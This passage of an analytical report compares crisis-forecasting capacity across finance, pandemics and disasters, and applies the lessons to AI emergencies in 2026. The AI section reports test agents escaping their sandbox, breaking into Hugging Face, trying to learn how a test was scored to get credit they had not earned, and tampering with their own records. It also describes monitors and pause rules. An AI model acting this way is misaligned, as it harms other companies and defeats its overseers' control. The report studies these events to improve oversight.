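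In July 2010 European regulators ran a similar test on 91 banks, backed by a weaker promise of public money, and found a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by the end of November the cost of supporting the country's banks had helped force the Irish government to seek an international rescue.

### What governments built afterwards

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required regular stress tests. The Federal Reserve now tests large banks against a hypothetical recession, and since 2020 a formula has used the results to help set each bank's capital requirement. The formula provides a decision threshold of the kind Japan's evacuation planners lacked. A bank that does poorly must automatically hold more capital or pay out less to shareholders.

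The Act also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where the heads of the main regulatory agencies discuss risks that none of them oversees alone. Congress set up the Office of Financial Research inside the Treasury to supply the Council with data and research. The Office could write rules on data standards and subpoena data from financial companies. Large hedge funds began to file confidential reports on their borrowing and investments, and firms that trade derivatives had to report their contracts to central databases.

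Lehman's failure prompted work on legal entity identifiers, 20-character codes that identify each company the same way in every database and record which company owns it. Early adopters gained little from the codes because they still had to match customers who had none, so firms had a reason to wait for each other. Governments overcame this reluctance by endorsing a global system in 2011 and requiring the codes for derivatives trades. There were about 683,000 codes by October 2017. The Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* puts the total at nearly 3.1 million in 2025.

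Other reforms left older practices in place. Feldberg (2020), in *Fixing financial data to assess systemic risk*, points out that American banks still filed their main report quarterly, six weeks after the quarter ended, and that the report grouped together loans of very different risk. The Office of Financial Research had to negotiate for several years to obtain the Federal Reserve's stress-test data. None of the world's 34 most systemically important banks yet met the international standard for adding up their own risks. Feldberg had been a senior official at the Office and wanted it to have more power, but each of these complaints is specific enough for others to check.

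### Measuring systemic risk with SRISK

Researchers also tried to condense systemic risk into numbers that they could follow from day to day. One of the best known is SRISK, which Viral Acharya, Christian Brownlees, Robert Engle and others developed after the crisis. It estimates how much capital a firm would lack if the whole stock market fell sharply, usually by 40 per cent over six months. Unlike a supervisor's stress test, it needs only a firm's published debts and its share price:

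SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × W × (1 − L)

Here D is the firm's debt, W is the market value of its shares, and L is the fraction of that value the shares would be expected to lose in the crash. The researchers estimate L from how strongly the shares have moved with the market in the past. The capital the firm should have, as a fraction of its total size, is k, often 8 per cent.

Suppose a bank has debts of $900 billion, its shares are worth $60 billion, and they would lose half their value in a crash. Then:

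SRISK = 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 60 × 0.5 = 72 − 27.6 = $44.4 billion

After the crash, the bank's shares would be worth $30 billion and its total size would be $930 billion. It should have equity equal to 8 per cent of that, or $74.4 billion, so it would be $44.4 billion short. Adding up the shortfalls of all firms that have one gives an estimate of what a rescue might cost.

Brownlees and Engle tested the measure on data from before the crisis. It ranked Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the most dangerous firms as of early 2005. By the end of September 2008, four of the five had failed or needed a buyer or a government takeover. The result is impressive, but it is not a track record like the National Hurricane Center's archive, because researchers who design a measure after a crisis know which firms it ought to pick out.

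Other tests have been less encouraging. Sylvain Benoit and colleagues found that rankings from SRISK and similar measures largely match rankings of firms by total debt or by how closely their shares follow the market. Stefano Giglio, Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt examined 19 measures of systemic risk over several decades. Few predicted economic downturns well on their own, but an index combining them did better, as ensembles did in epidemic forecasting. The Office of Financial Research compared 11 measures across the crises of 1929, 1987, 1998 and 2008, and concluded that gaps in the data limited all of them.

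SRISK is a reasonable guide to which firms would be expensive to rescue, but it predicts the timing of crises poorly. Because it depends on share prices, it is also likely to be low during a boom, when investors are confident and the danger may be growing.

### The Treasury market in March 2020

When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, investors at first bought US Treasury bonds, as they usually do when frightened. In the second week of March, many began selling them to raise cash. Prices fell and dealers struggled to handle the volume, although this is normally the world's easiest bond market to trade in.

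Regulators had far more data than in 2008. They could follow prices by the minute, and securities dealers reported their trades. Banks had passed years of stress tests and were not the source of the trouble. But according to Feldberg, regulators could not tell who was selling billions of dollars of bonds or who had borrowed too much to buy them. Banks did not yet report their Treasury trades. Data were limited on hedge funds and on repos that two firms arranged directly with each other, without a clearing house.

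The Federal Reserve acted anyway, offering huge loans to dealers, promising on 23 March to buy as many bonds as necessary, and buying more than $1 trillion of Treasuries by the middle of April. The market calmed down. Researchers established only later that the largest sellers had included foreign investors, mutual funds, and hedge funds that had bought bonds with borrowed money.

Feldberg argues that better information might have allowed a more targeted response. That is plausible but hard to show, because falling prices were enough to justify buying bonds, and a slower, more precise intervention might have done more harm. The missing data mattered more for prevention, because a regulator who had seen hedge funds' repo borrowing grow in 2018 and 2019 could have asked how the funds would repay it in a panic.

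The Office of Financial Research pointed out the gap in repo data in its first annual report in 2012. It ran a voluntary trial with nine banking groups in 2015, then narrowed the project and in 2019 began collecting data only on repos that went through a clearing house. The office's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) dates the start of permanent collection for the remaining direct repos to December 2024, 12 years after the office first reported the gap and after a second crisis in the same market. This collection added over $5 trillion of lending to the $7 trillion that regulators could already observe.

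### The Office of Financial Research to 2026

The Office was shrinking as its new data arrived. Schroeder (2018) reported an earlier round of cuts, in which around 40 employees learned in August 2018 that they would lose their jobs. Staff numbers grew again from 2021, then fell much further. The table gives the Office's spending and its staff, measured as full-time posts averaged over each fiscal year.

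| Fiscal year | Spending | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $70.5 million | 111 |
| 2022 | $76.7 million | 119 |
| 2023 | $98.9 million | 134 |
| 2024 | $119.1 million | 162 |
| 2025 | $100.5 million | 189 |
| 2026 (estimate) | $85.5 million | 72 |
| 2027 (estimate) | $62.0 million | 72 |

The workforce fell by 47 per cent during 2025, which the average for the year does not show. Spending in 2026 includes more than $20 million in one-off costs, such as severance pay, and the end of these costs accounts for nearly all of the planned drop in spending in 2027.

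Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) reports that the Office of Financial Research had 196 employees when President Trump's second term began and about 100 in March 2026, when managers announced layoffs to take effect by mid-May. The data team was already down to a few people. The Office has also closed the shared computer system on which member agencies of the Financial Stability Oversight Council could analyse data together. The Office's *Strategic Plan FY25-26* had named that system as one of the main ways it would meet its goals.

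Republican critics say the Office duplicates other agencies' work, and this criticism has some merit. The New York Fed regularly publishes its own assessment of American banks. *Banking System Vulnerability* (Crosignani, Eisenbach and Fringuellotti, 2026) bases that assessment on four models and data up to the middle of 2026. But no other agency had collected the missing repo data. Saving public money is also a weak argument for the cuts, because fees from large financial companies pay for the Office.

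Members of Congress have tried several times to abolish the Office of Financial Research or cut its funding. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* lists a bill that passed the House in 2017, three later bills from Senator Ted Cruz, and a provision proposed for the 2025 budget law that would have sharply limited the Office's funding. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled out that provision on procedural grounds. In January 2026 Representative Bill Foster introduced a bill to guarantee the Office a minimum budget and staff, according to GARP (2026), a professional association for risk managers. The Office still has its legal powers but far fewer staff. The Council it serves is also shrinking, with a planned limit of 19 staff in its secretariat.

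### Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023

Missing data had little to do with Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The bank served technology companies, whose deposits helped to triple its size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Its year-end accounts showed $15 billion of losses on bonds it had not sold, almost as much as its $16 billion of capital. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the government insurance limit, so most customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

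Information about Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses was in documents that supervisors could read, and much of it was public. In February 2023, the newsletter writer Byrne Hobart pointed out that the bank would have been insolvent if it had valued its bonds at market prices. Federal Reserve supervisors had also noticed weaknesses, and when the bank failed it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

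The standard tools were of little help. Congress had relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018, and Silicon Valley Bank would not have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. Earlier tests might have missed the problem, because the harshest scenarios of 2022 and 2023 assumed that interest rates would fall. SRISK would not have distinguished the bank from others either. In early March the bank had debts of about $195 billion and shares worth about $16 billion. Assuming those shares would halve in a crash, the formula gives a shortfall of roughly $8 billion. But on that assumption any bank whose debts exceed 5.75 times its market value has a shortfall, and several of the country's largest banks were above that level.

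On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and asked to withdraw another $100 billion the following morning. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. They still did not fully understand how quickly depositors might leave together when they knew each other and could move money by phone.

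Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, concluded in April 2023 that supervisors had not fully appreciated Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses and had not acted forcefully enough on those they found. Barr was reviewing his own organisation, but the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reached a similar view. The regulators had data, trained people and a direct channel to the bank's managers, but no rule required them to make a decision when losses on bonds approached the value of the bank's capital.

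As in 2009, officials acted quickly once the crisis was obvious. Within two days they guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York, and created a new lending programme for other banks.

### How monitoring changes what it measures

Bankers, unlike hurricanes, change their behaviour because forecasters are watching them. Economists call this reflexivity, and it is a problem for any forecast about people, including forecasts of AI development.

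Eichner and colleagues trace part of the 2008 crisis to lessons from earlier failures. The securities firm Drexel Burnham Lambert, which collapsed in 1990, had depended on short-term loans without collateral. Regulators and analysts then watched that kind of borrowing closely, so firms switched to repos, where the lender holds a security as collateral. In 1990 the security was almost always a government bond, which tends to gain value in a panic. By 2007 bonds of that quality made up only about a third of the market, and much of the rest included products tied to mortgages. Bear Stearns told investors in its report for 2006 that it relied on secured funding to avoid the risk that lenders would leave, but its repo lenders left in March 2008.

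After large losses in the late 1980s and early 1990s, managers and regulators tracked who held the riskiest slices of bonds made from pools of mortgages. Banks offered buyers better terms on those slices, which made the middle slices hard to sell. Some banks repackaged the middle slices into new bonds, most of which received the highest credit rating. The monitoring of risky slices did not flag these new bonds, and Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS ended up holding tens of billions of dollars of them.

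These examples come from people who knew the outcome, and firms also had ordinary commercial reasons to use repos and repackage bonds. But Silicon Valley Bank is a clearer case. In 2022 its internal model showed that it was taking more interest-rate risk than its limits allowed. Its managers changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits, and the measured risk fell although the bank still held the same bonds.

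Eichner and colleagues propose that analysts first use broad, stable statistics to notice anything unusual, such as households suddenly becoming borrowers, and then gather specialised data on whatever seems to be causing it. Firms would find it harder to hide risk in areas the regular statistics don't cover, because they could not predict which data analysts would seek. This approach requires skilled people with the freedom and legal power to investigate, and that capacity is harder to maintain than a fixed set of reports.

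Warnings can also cause the event they describe. In September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Customers queued to withdraw their savings the next morning, and stopped only after the government guaranteed their deposits three days later. Lehman's managers avoided planning for bankruptcy partly because they believed that planning for it would cause it. Regulators who keep quiet for the same reason may prevent a run, but they leave everyone else unprepared.

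The Treasury had promised capital before regulators published any results from the 2009 stress test, so investors who learned that a bank was short of capital had less reason to flee. A warning without such a promise is far more dangerous, which may help explain why supervisors often keep their concerns about individual banks confidential.

Regulators must also decide how much to reveal about the tests themselves. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress-test models in full and inviting comments on the scenarios in advance. Banks had long complained that they could not plan for requirements based on secret calculations, and outsiders can find errors in a published model. Barr, by then an ordinary member of the Federal Reserve's board, opposed the change. A bank that knows exactly how the model treats each loan can choose loans that score well, whether or not they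 are safe.

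## Analytic capacity for AI emergencies in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, running programs and using other software. Nobody had told these agents to attack another company. Both companies already had security staff, detailed records and AI tools for reading those records. But they lacked clear rules for stopping a test, and OpenAI had to improvise an outside investigation.

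### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure how well several models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, and some then searched other companies' systems for help with their tasks. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

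| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent sending unauthorised messages, and agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to one of the hacking tests, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after repairs |
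| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | A new security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | The companies match their evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were involved |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know during the attack that its agents were hacking another company, but its staff had been receiving useful data for weeks. On 27 June they correctly traced an alert to a hacking test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI acknowledges that the managers handling the 5 July incident did not understand the importance of the agents' messages to each other, although another team had seen such messages in May. As at Fukushima,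 one part of the organisation had information that did not reach decision-makers in another.

Each company also held evidence that the other needed. OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. It replied that its own investigation had already led it to replace two of the credentials, and that an OpenAI address appeared in its records. The two companies made the connection within a day of OpenAI's alert, but four days after Hugging Face's public announcement.

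OpenAI took longer to shut everything down. It stopped the hacking test on 20 July and reported that it had shut down all work using the research model's family by 23 July. It stopped all training and use of the model itself on 25 July, then found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

Hugging Face first detected the break-in through a system that uses language models to pick out real threats from security data, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then used AI agents to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 actions.

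OpenAI had AI monitors that might have caught the agents earlier. The monitors read the reasoning that its models write out as they work, and by July they covered many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the hacking tests. OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the records and found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from the incident, so the result benefits from hindsight, as does SRISK's success on data from before 2008.

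OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for training and tests in which its more capable models use software tools. Under a new rule, staff are also expected to pause the activity when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. No such rule applied on 27 June, so staff who were unsure could let the test run.

### Six days of outside access

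OpenAI asked the security company CrowdStrike to help check its technical findings and invited two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Platformer pointed out that no law required this. There was also no established procedure to follow. In the week after OpenAI's announcement, METR proposed a structured process for investigating such incidents, The Decoder reported.

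The parties agreed on terms on 29 July, eight days after that announcement. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

They had unusually good access to some of the evidence. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged between agents. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the model responsible for about 95 per cent of the activity, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, including for its own researchers. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search them directly.

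The evidence improved with each visit. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much larger set for the third visit. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. A team limited to the planned two-day visit would have had to work from the smaller selection.

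The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get credit for tasks they could not complete honestly, many of which were impossible. OpenAI separately found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

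Other questions were outside the agreement. The investigators did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The period they examined ended on 13 July, so they did not study the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI has published its own account of some of these matters, but METR did not check it.

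OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, apart from cases it identifies, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgements during drafting. The findings about the agents' behaviour are fairly strong because they rest on raw records. A government deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume its work would also have needed answers to the excluded questions.

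### AI as an investigator

The three investigators could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to the equivalent of millions of words. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. Between the first visit and the third, OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of a word). METR believes an investigation of this kind would otherwise have been infeasible in the time available.

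The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. When one of those agents used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

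GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they could not rule this out and doubted they would have noticed. They checked its work by hand where they could, though its reports ran to well over a thousand pages.

The investigation therefore depended on epistemic AI with no suitable track record. Investigators could have measured its error rate beforehand by testing it on older incidents that people had already analysed by hand. Instead, they learned about its weaknesses by finding mistakes during the investigation.

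### Incident reports required by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The office has cybersecurity staff, but the law does not create a team of AI analysts to study the reports. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary of them every year.

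New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours to report an incident. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already receives cyberattack reports from banks and insurers within 72 hours, so it has experience running such a system. But the new office will start without an archive of earlier AI cases or staff who have handled one together.

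It is unclear whether the July break-in would count as a critical safety incident in California. The law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and this one caused neither. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents tried to fool an automatic scorer and tampered with some of their own records, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A company's lawyers could reasonably argue either way, and a reporting law works poorly if it may not cover the most instructive case so far.

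The deadlines also begin when a company discovers an incident. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day limit on 4 August. The attack on Hugging Face had ended on 13 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Reports on this timetable can help officials learn from an incident and notice patterns across companies, but they are too slow to guide decisions while agents are still active, unless the company detects the problem much sooner.

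### Government institutes

Britain and the United States both have government bodies that test advanced AI. The British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and is much smaller. Congress provided up to $10 million for the center in the 2026 fiscal year.

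Both institutes have mainly tested models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, often before release and by agreement with the developer. This work gives them trained people and working relationships with the companies, which would take a long time to build in an emergency. But investigating an incident differs from testing a model because it requires a company's internal records and staff who can explain them.

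The British institute has some direct experience of the problem, having reported on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cybersecurity tests. METR cites that report as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised ways to communicate. In July, however, the outside investigators OpenAI named were a security company and two non-profits. These groups had the skills, but their access depended on OpenAI's invitation, whereas bank supervisors in 2009 could legally demand the data they needed.

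The institutes may also need to work together, because an AI system can cause harm in several countries at once. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with such institutes collaborate on managing the risks of automated AI research and on technical ways to verify an agreement.

### What crisis exercises have found

Exercises are another way to find missing components before an emergency. In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 AI specialists from government and industry to practise responding to an attack on an AI system. It held a second exercise that September, and in January 2025 it published a guide explaining what information companies could voluntarily share and with whom.

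RAND has run exercises in which players act as senior American officials during a major cyberattack that might have come from a foreign state, terrorists or an AI system acting by itself. The players found it hard to choose a response before they knew who or what was responsible. In the real case in July, Hugging Face had detected the attack and was investigating it, but only evidence from OpenAI established whose agents were involved.

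Exercises can expose a missing contact or an unclear rule. They are weaker evidence of how well officials would decide, because the organisers choose the scenario and the players know that nothing is at stake. An exercise about deliberate attackers might also have missed the difficulty at OpenAI, where staff had to recognise that a routine test had become a security incident.

### An estimate of delay within a day

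On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next AI model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve security and make the model's behaviour safer. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, attributed the decision to higher safety standards and not to a particular incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

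A forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published an estimate of the effect the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The group calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought the true figure was slightly higher.

The group could answer quickly because it already had a model and had spent months studying ways to slow AI development. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a model that predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best people at almost all mental tasks. In the model's first stage, AI takes over more of the coding. In the second, it gets better at research judgement, such as choosing which experiments to run, and in the third, it speeds up the research that produces better AI.

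The model's inputs include computing power, human and AI labour, and the time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR measures the time horizon by giving AI systems tasks of different lengths. Other inputs are judgements, such as how long the time horizon must become before AI can automate coding. In early 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, one of the model's developers cut that estimate from three years to one because a new AI model had impressed him. His median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

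The small estimated effect of Anthropic's delay makes sense if most research continues. Anthropic postponed one large training run, but its staff could keep improving their methods and use them when the run began. Lifland estimated a larger effect for a rule requiring companies to wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research. If companies followed this rule throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

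Other models offer a partial check. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) concludes that if the growth of computing power halves, the growth of the time horizon also halves. By that rule, a complete six-week halt in the growth of computing power would delay progress by about six weeks. Anthropic's delay to one training run was a much smaller disruption, so a shorter effect is plausible. But the rule depends on an assumption that excludes faster progress from better software alone, one of the possibilities the AI Futures Project considers most important.

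METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It gives late 2032 as the median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research. Its assumptions are deliberately conservative, and readers can more easily see how each one affects the result. Running both models on the same proposed delay would show how much the answer depends on the 25 extra parameters.

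Nobody can check the estimate of two to three days directly, because it depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had not delayed. Researchers can check the model's other predictions, such as next year's time horizon, and trust its policy estimates more if those prove accurate. However, the AI Futures Project wants governments to pause AI research as soon as possible, so a finding that a voluntary delay achieves little suits its argument. The estimate was ready in time for the debate over new laws but too late to influence Anthropic's original decision.

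### AI forecasters and their scores

AI systems can also make forecasts themselves. The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests models with questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot have been in the models' training data. About half of the questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets and cover subjects such as elections and wars. The rest are generated from regularly updated data, including share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict.

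The test uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the institute put the best AI model at 0.101 and a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, at 0.081. The AI model's error was therefore about 25 per cent larger. From the trend in scores, the institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

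AI had already beaten most human entrants in some open contests. In the summer 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred participants. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the 2025 results probably understate what AI forecasters can do now. Those results do not show how well AI forecasts the behaviour of other AI systems, which officials would need to know in an AI emergency.

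There is little public evidence that any government or AI laboratory bases important decisions on such forecasts. OpenAI and Hugging Face describe using AI to detect suspicious activity and work out what happened. OpenAI has gone furthest by linking alerts from its monitors to a rule for pausing work. It eventually aims to let automated systems shut down the most dangerous activity without waiting for a person.

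## What the historical cases show together

The table compares the six historical cases on the seven components of decision-support capacity, at the time given in each column. "Built ahead" means the component was ready when the crisis began, and "partly built" means it existed but had a serious gap. "Improvised" means people made most of it during the crisis, and "missing" means officials took the main decisions without it. These ratings are judgements, and a reader could reasonably move several of them by one step.

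| Component | Berlin and Cuba, 1961–62 | Hurricanes, 2025 | Fukushima, 2011 | British COVID-19 modelling, 2020 | American COVID-19 hub, 2020 | American banks, 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data stream | Partly built | Built ahead | Partly built | Partly built | Improvised | Partly built |
| Model | Partly built | Built ahead | Built ahead | Partly built | Improvised | Partly built |
| Trained people | Built ahead | Built ahead | Built ahead | Built ahead | Partly built | Built ahead |
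| Formats and scoring | Missing | Built ahead | Partly built | Partly built | Partly built | Improvised |
| Decision threshold | Missing | Built ahead | Partly built | Improvised | Missing | Improvised |
| Channel | Partly built | Built ahead | Partly built | Built ahead | Built ahead | Built ahead |
| Trust | Partly built | Built ahead | Missing | Partly built | Partly built | Improvised |

Every case began with at least some trained people. Even the newcomers who joined the American COVID-19 Forecast Hub had learned to build statistical models elsewhere. Decision thresholds were the rarest component, and only the hurricane forecasters had them ready.

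The number of components in place is a poor guide to which capacity officials used. At Fukushima, Japan had at least part of six of the seven components, but the officials who ordered evacuations ignored the forecasts. American bank regulators had at least part of only four in early 2009, yet their stress test persuaded investors to put money into weak banks. The regulators could improvise what they lacked because they had legal power over the banks. Japanese officials had no rule for acting on the forecasts and did not write one during the emergency.

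### What people improvised within weeks

Researchers produced new models quickly in 2020. The University of Washington's institute built its first COVID-19 model in March, and Imperial College's model for routine use took about two months. Working this fast hurt quality, since the Washington model's ranges were far too narrow. RAND's study of bomber bases took two and a half years, but its researchers first had to work out which question to ask, whereas the modellers of 2020 could adapt methods that epidemiologists already used.

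Analysts also gathered quickly. Imperial's COVID-19 team grew from five people to about 80 in two months, and more than 90 groups eventually sent forecasts to the American hub. Public data displays were quick to set up too. Johns Hopkins University compiled death counts that any forecaster could use, and the news site FiveThirtyEight ran a forecast tracker.

### What took longer

Johns Hopkins could compile its counts because health authorities were publishing theirs. Data that another organisation holds privately are much harder to get. British modellers waited more than six weeks after the first meeting of the government's scientific advisory group for a detailed list of cases. The US Office of Financial Research took 12 years to start permanently collecting the repo data it had said were missing. In 2009, bank regulators obtained confidential loan data in weeks, but they already had the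 right to demand them.

The American influenza contest took two seasons to settle its scoring rules, and the COVID-19 hub started quickly because it built on that experience. But Britain's modelling committee combined several models within months without any earlier contest.

To set a decision threshold, someone has to accept its downsides in advance. In Britain, a limit on how far demand could exceed hospital capacity emerged about seven weeks after the advisory group first met. Japan had revised its evacuation rules to rely on measured radiation by 2015, four years after the Fukushima accident. American regulators, however, set a capital standard for banks during the 2009 stress test, which took 86 days from announcement to results. A single group of agencies could impose that standard without negotiating it with everyone it affected.

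Officials were also slow to trust a surprising result, even when it reached them through an established channel. British advisers took 16 days to accept Imperial's estimate of the fatality ratio for planning, although they had known the team for years. Trust came faster in two other cases. Hurricane forecasters relied on Google DeepMind's new model within a season because they could score it against other models. Investors believed the results of the 2009 stress test partly because the Treasury had promised to cover any shortfall.

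### How standing capacity failed

Some organisations had prepared for the wrong question. British planners had prepared to flatten the peak of a pandemic, not to suppress it. American bank examiners before 2008 mostly watched individual banks while danger grew in the links between firms. RAND's basing team avoided this mistake by rejecting the question the Air Force had asked. Long preparation therefore need not lock an organisation into its original question, provided that analysts may challenge it and someone listens.

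In other cases the information was good enough to use, but nobody acted on it. Japan's radiation forecasts are the clearest example. Silicon Valley Bank is another, because supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it when it failed. A better model would have helped little in either case. Hurricane Katrina fits only partly, since most residents of New Orleans did leave before the storm.

Capacity can also shrink between crises. By Ferguson's account, the modelling work of England's public health agency shrank between 2009 and 2020. The Office of Financial Research also lost staff. It is harder to show that such losses caused bad decisions, and hurricane track forecasts were unusually accurate in a year of staff cuts at the National Weather Service.

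Governments have a political reason to neglect preparedness. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with government spending on disasters and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness before one. A government that lets preparedness lapse therefore risks few votes until the next disaster, and may gain some by paying for relief afterwards.

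More money can reverse decay, but it does not fix the other failures. An organisation preparing for the wrong question needs analysts with a broader remit, while one whose results go unused needs a rule for acting on them and officials who have practised applying that rule.

### When improvisation worked

People improvised best when they could reuse existing expertise, methods or data. The COVID-19 hub took forecasters and weekly routines from the influenza contest, and Imperial's first estimates of the fatality ratio used statistical methods from the SARS epidemic. DeepMind's engineers trained their hurricane model on 45 years of cyclone records. Reuse can also carry over old assumptions, such as the one in Imperial's simulation that children catch a virus as easily as adults.

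Legal authority mattered when improvisers needed something others did not want to give, as American bank regulators did in 2009. Public money mattered too. The European bank stress test of 2010 had weaker financial backing from governments and passed Irish banks that soon needed rescue.

The COVID-19 hub succeeded without legal authority of its own because its forecasters were volunteers and its first data were public, but it could not make anyone act on its forecasts. Its successors also depend on compulsory hospital reporting, which they cannot enforce themselves, and they lost part of their data when the government suspended that requirement in 2024.

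### Why the comparison may mislead

Governments tend to build forecasting systems for recurring hazards that they can measure. The National Hurricane Center issued 538 forecasts in two ocean basins in 2025, while Japan's radiation forecasters had only one major accident at home to test their system on. The hurricane forecasters' better results may therefore come from an easier problem as well as better preparation. Skill scores partly correct for this, but they cannot show how well the same organisation would forecast a hazard it had rarely seen.

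Finance gives another reason to doubt that preparation alone explains the hurricane forecasters' success. Governments have spent heavily on monitoring for financial crises, but the timing of these crises is still hard to predict. Financial crises are rare, and the people involved react to being watched.

There are also only six cases, and two of them come from the same pandemic. With seven components to choose from, it is easy to find a pattern that separates the successes from the failures. The outcomes were known before the components were sorted, so a component could have been called "missing" because the response failed.

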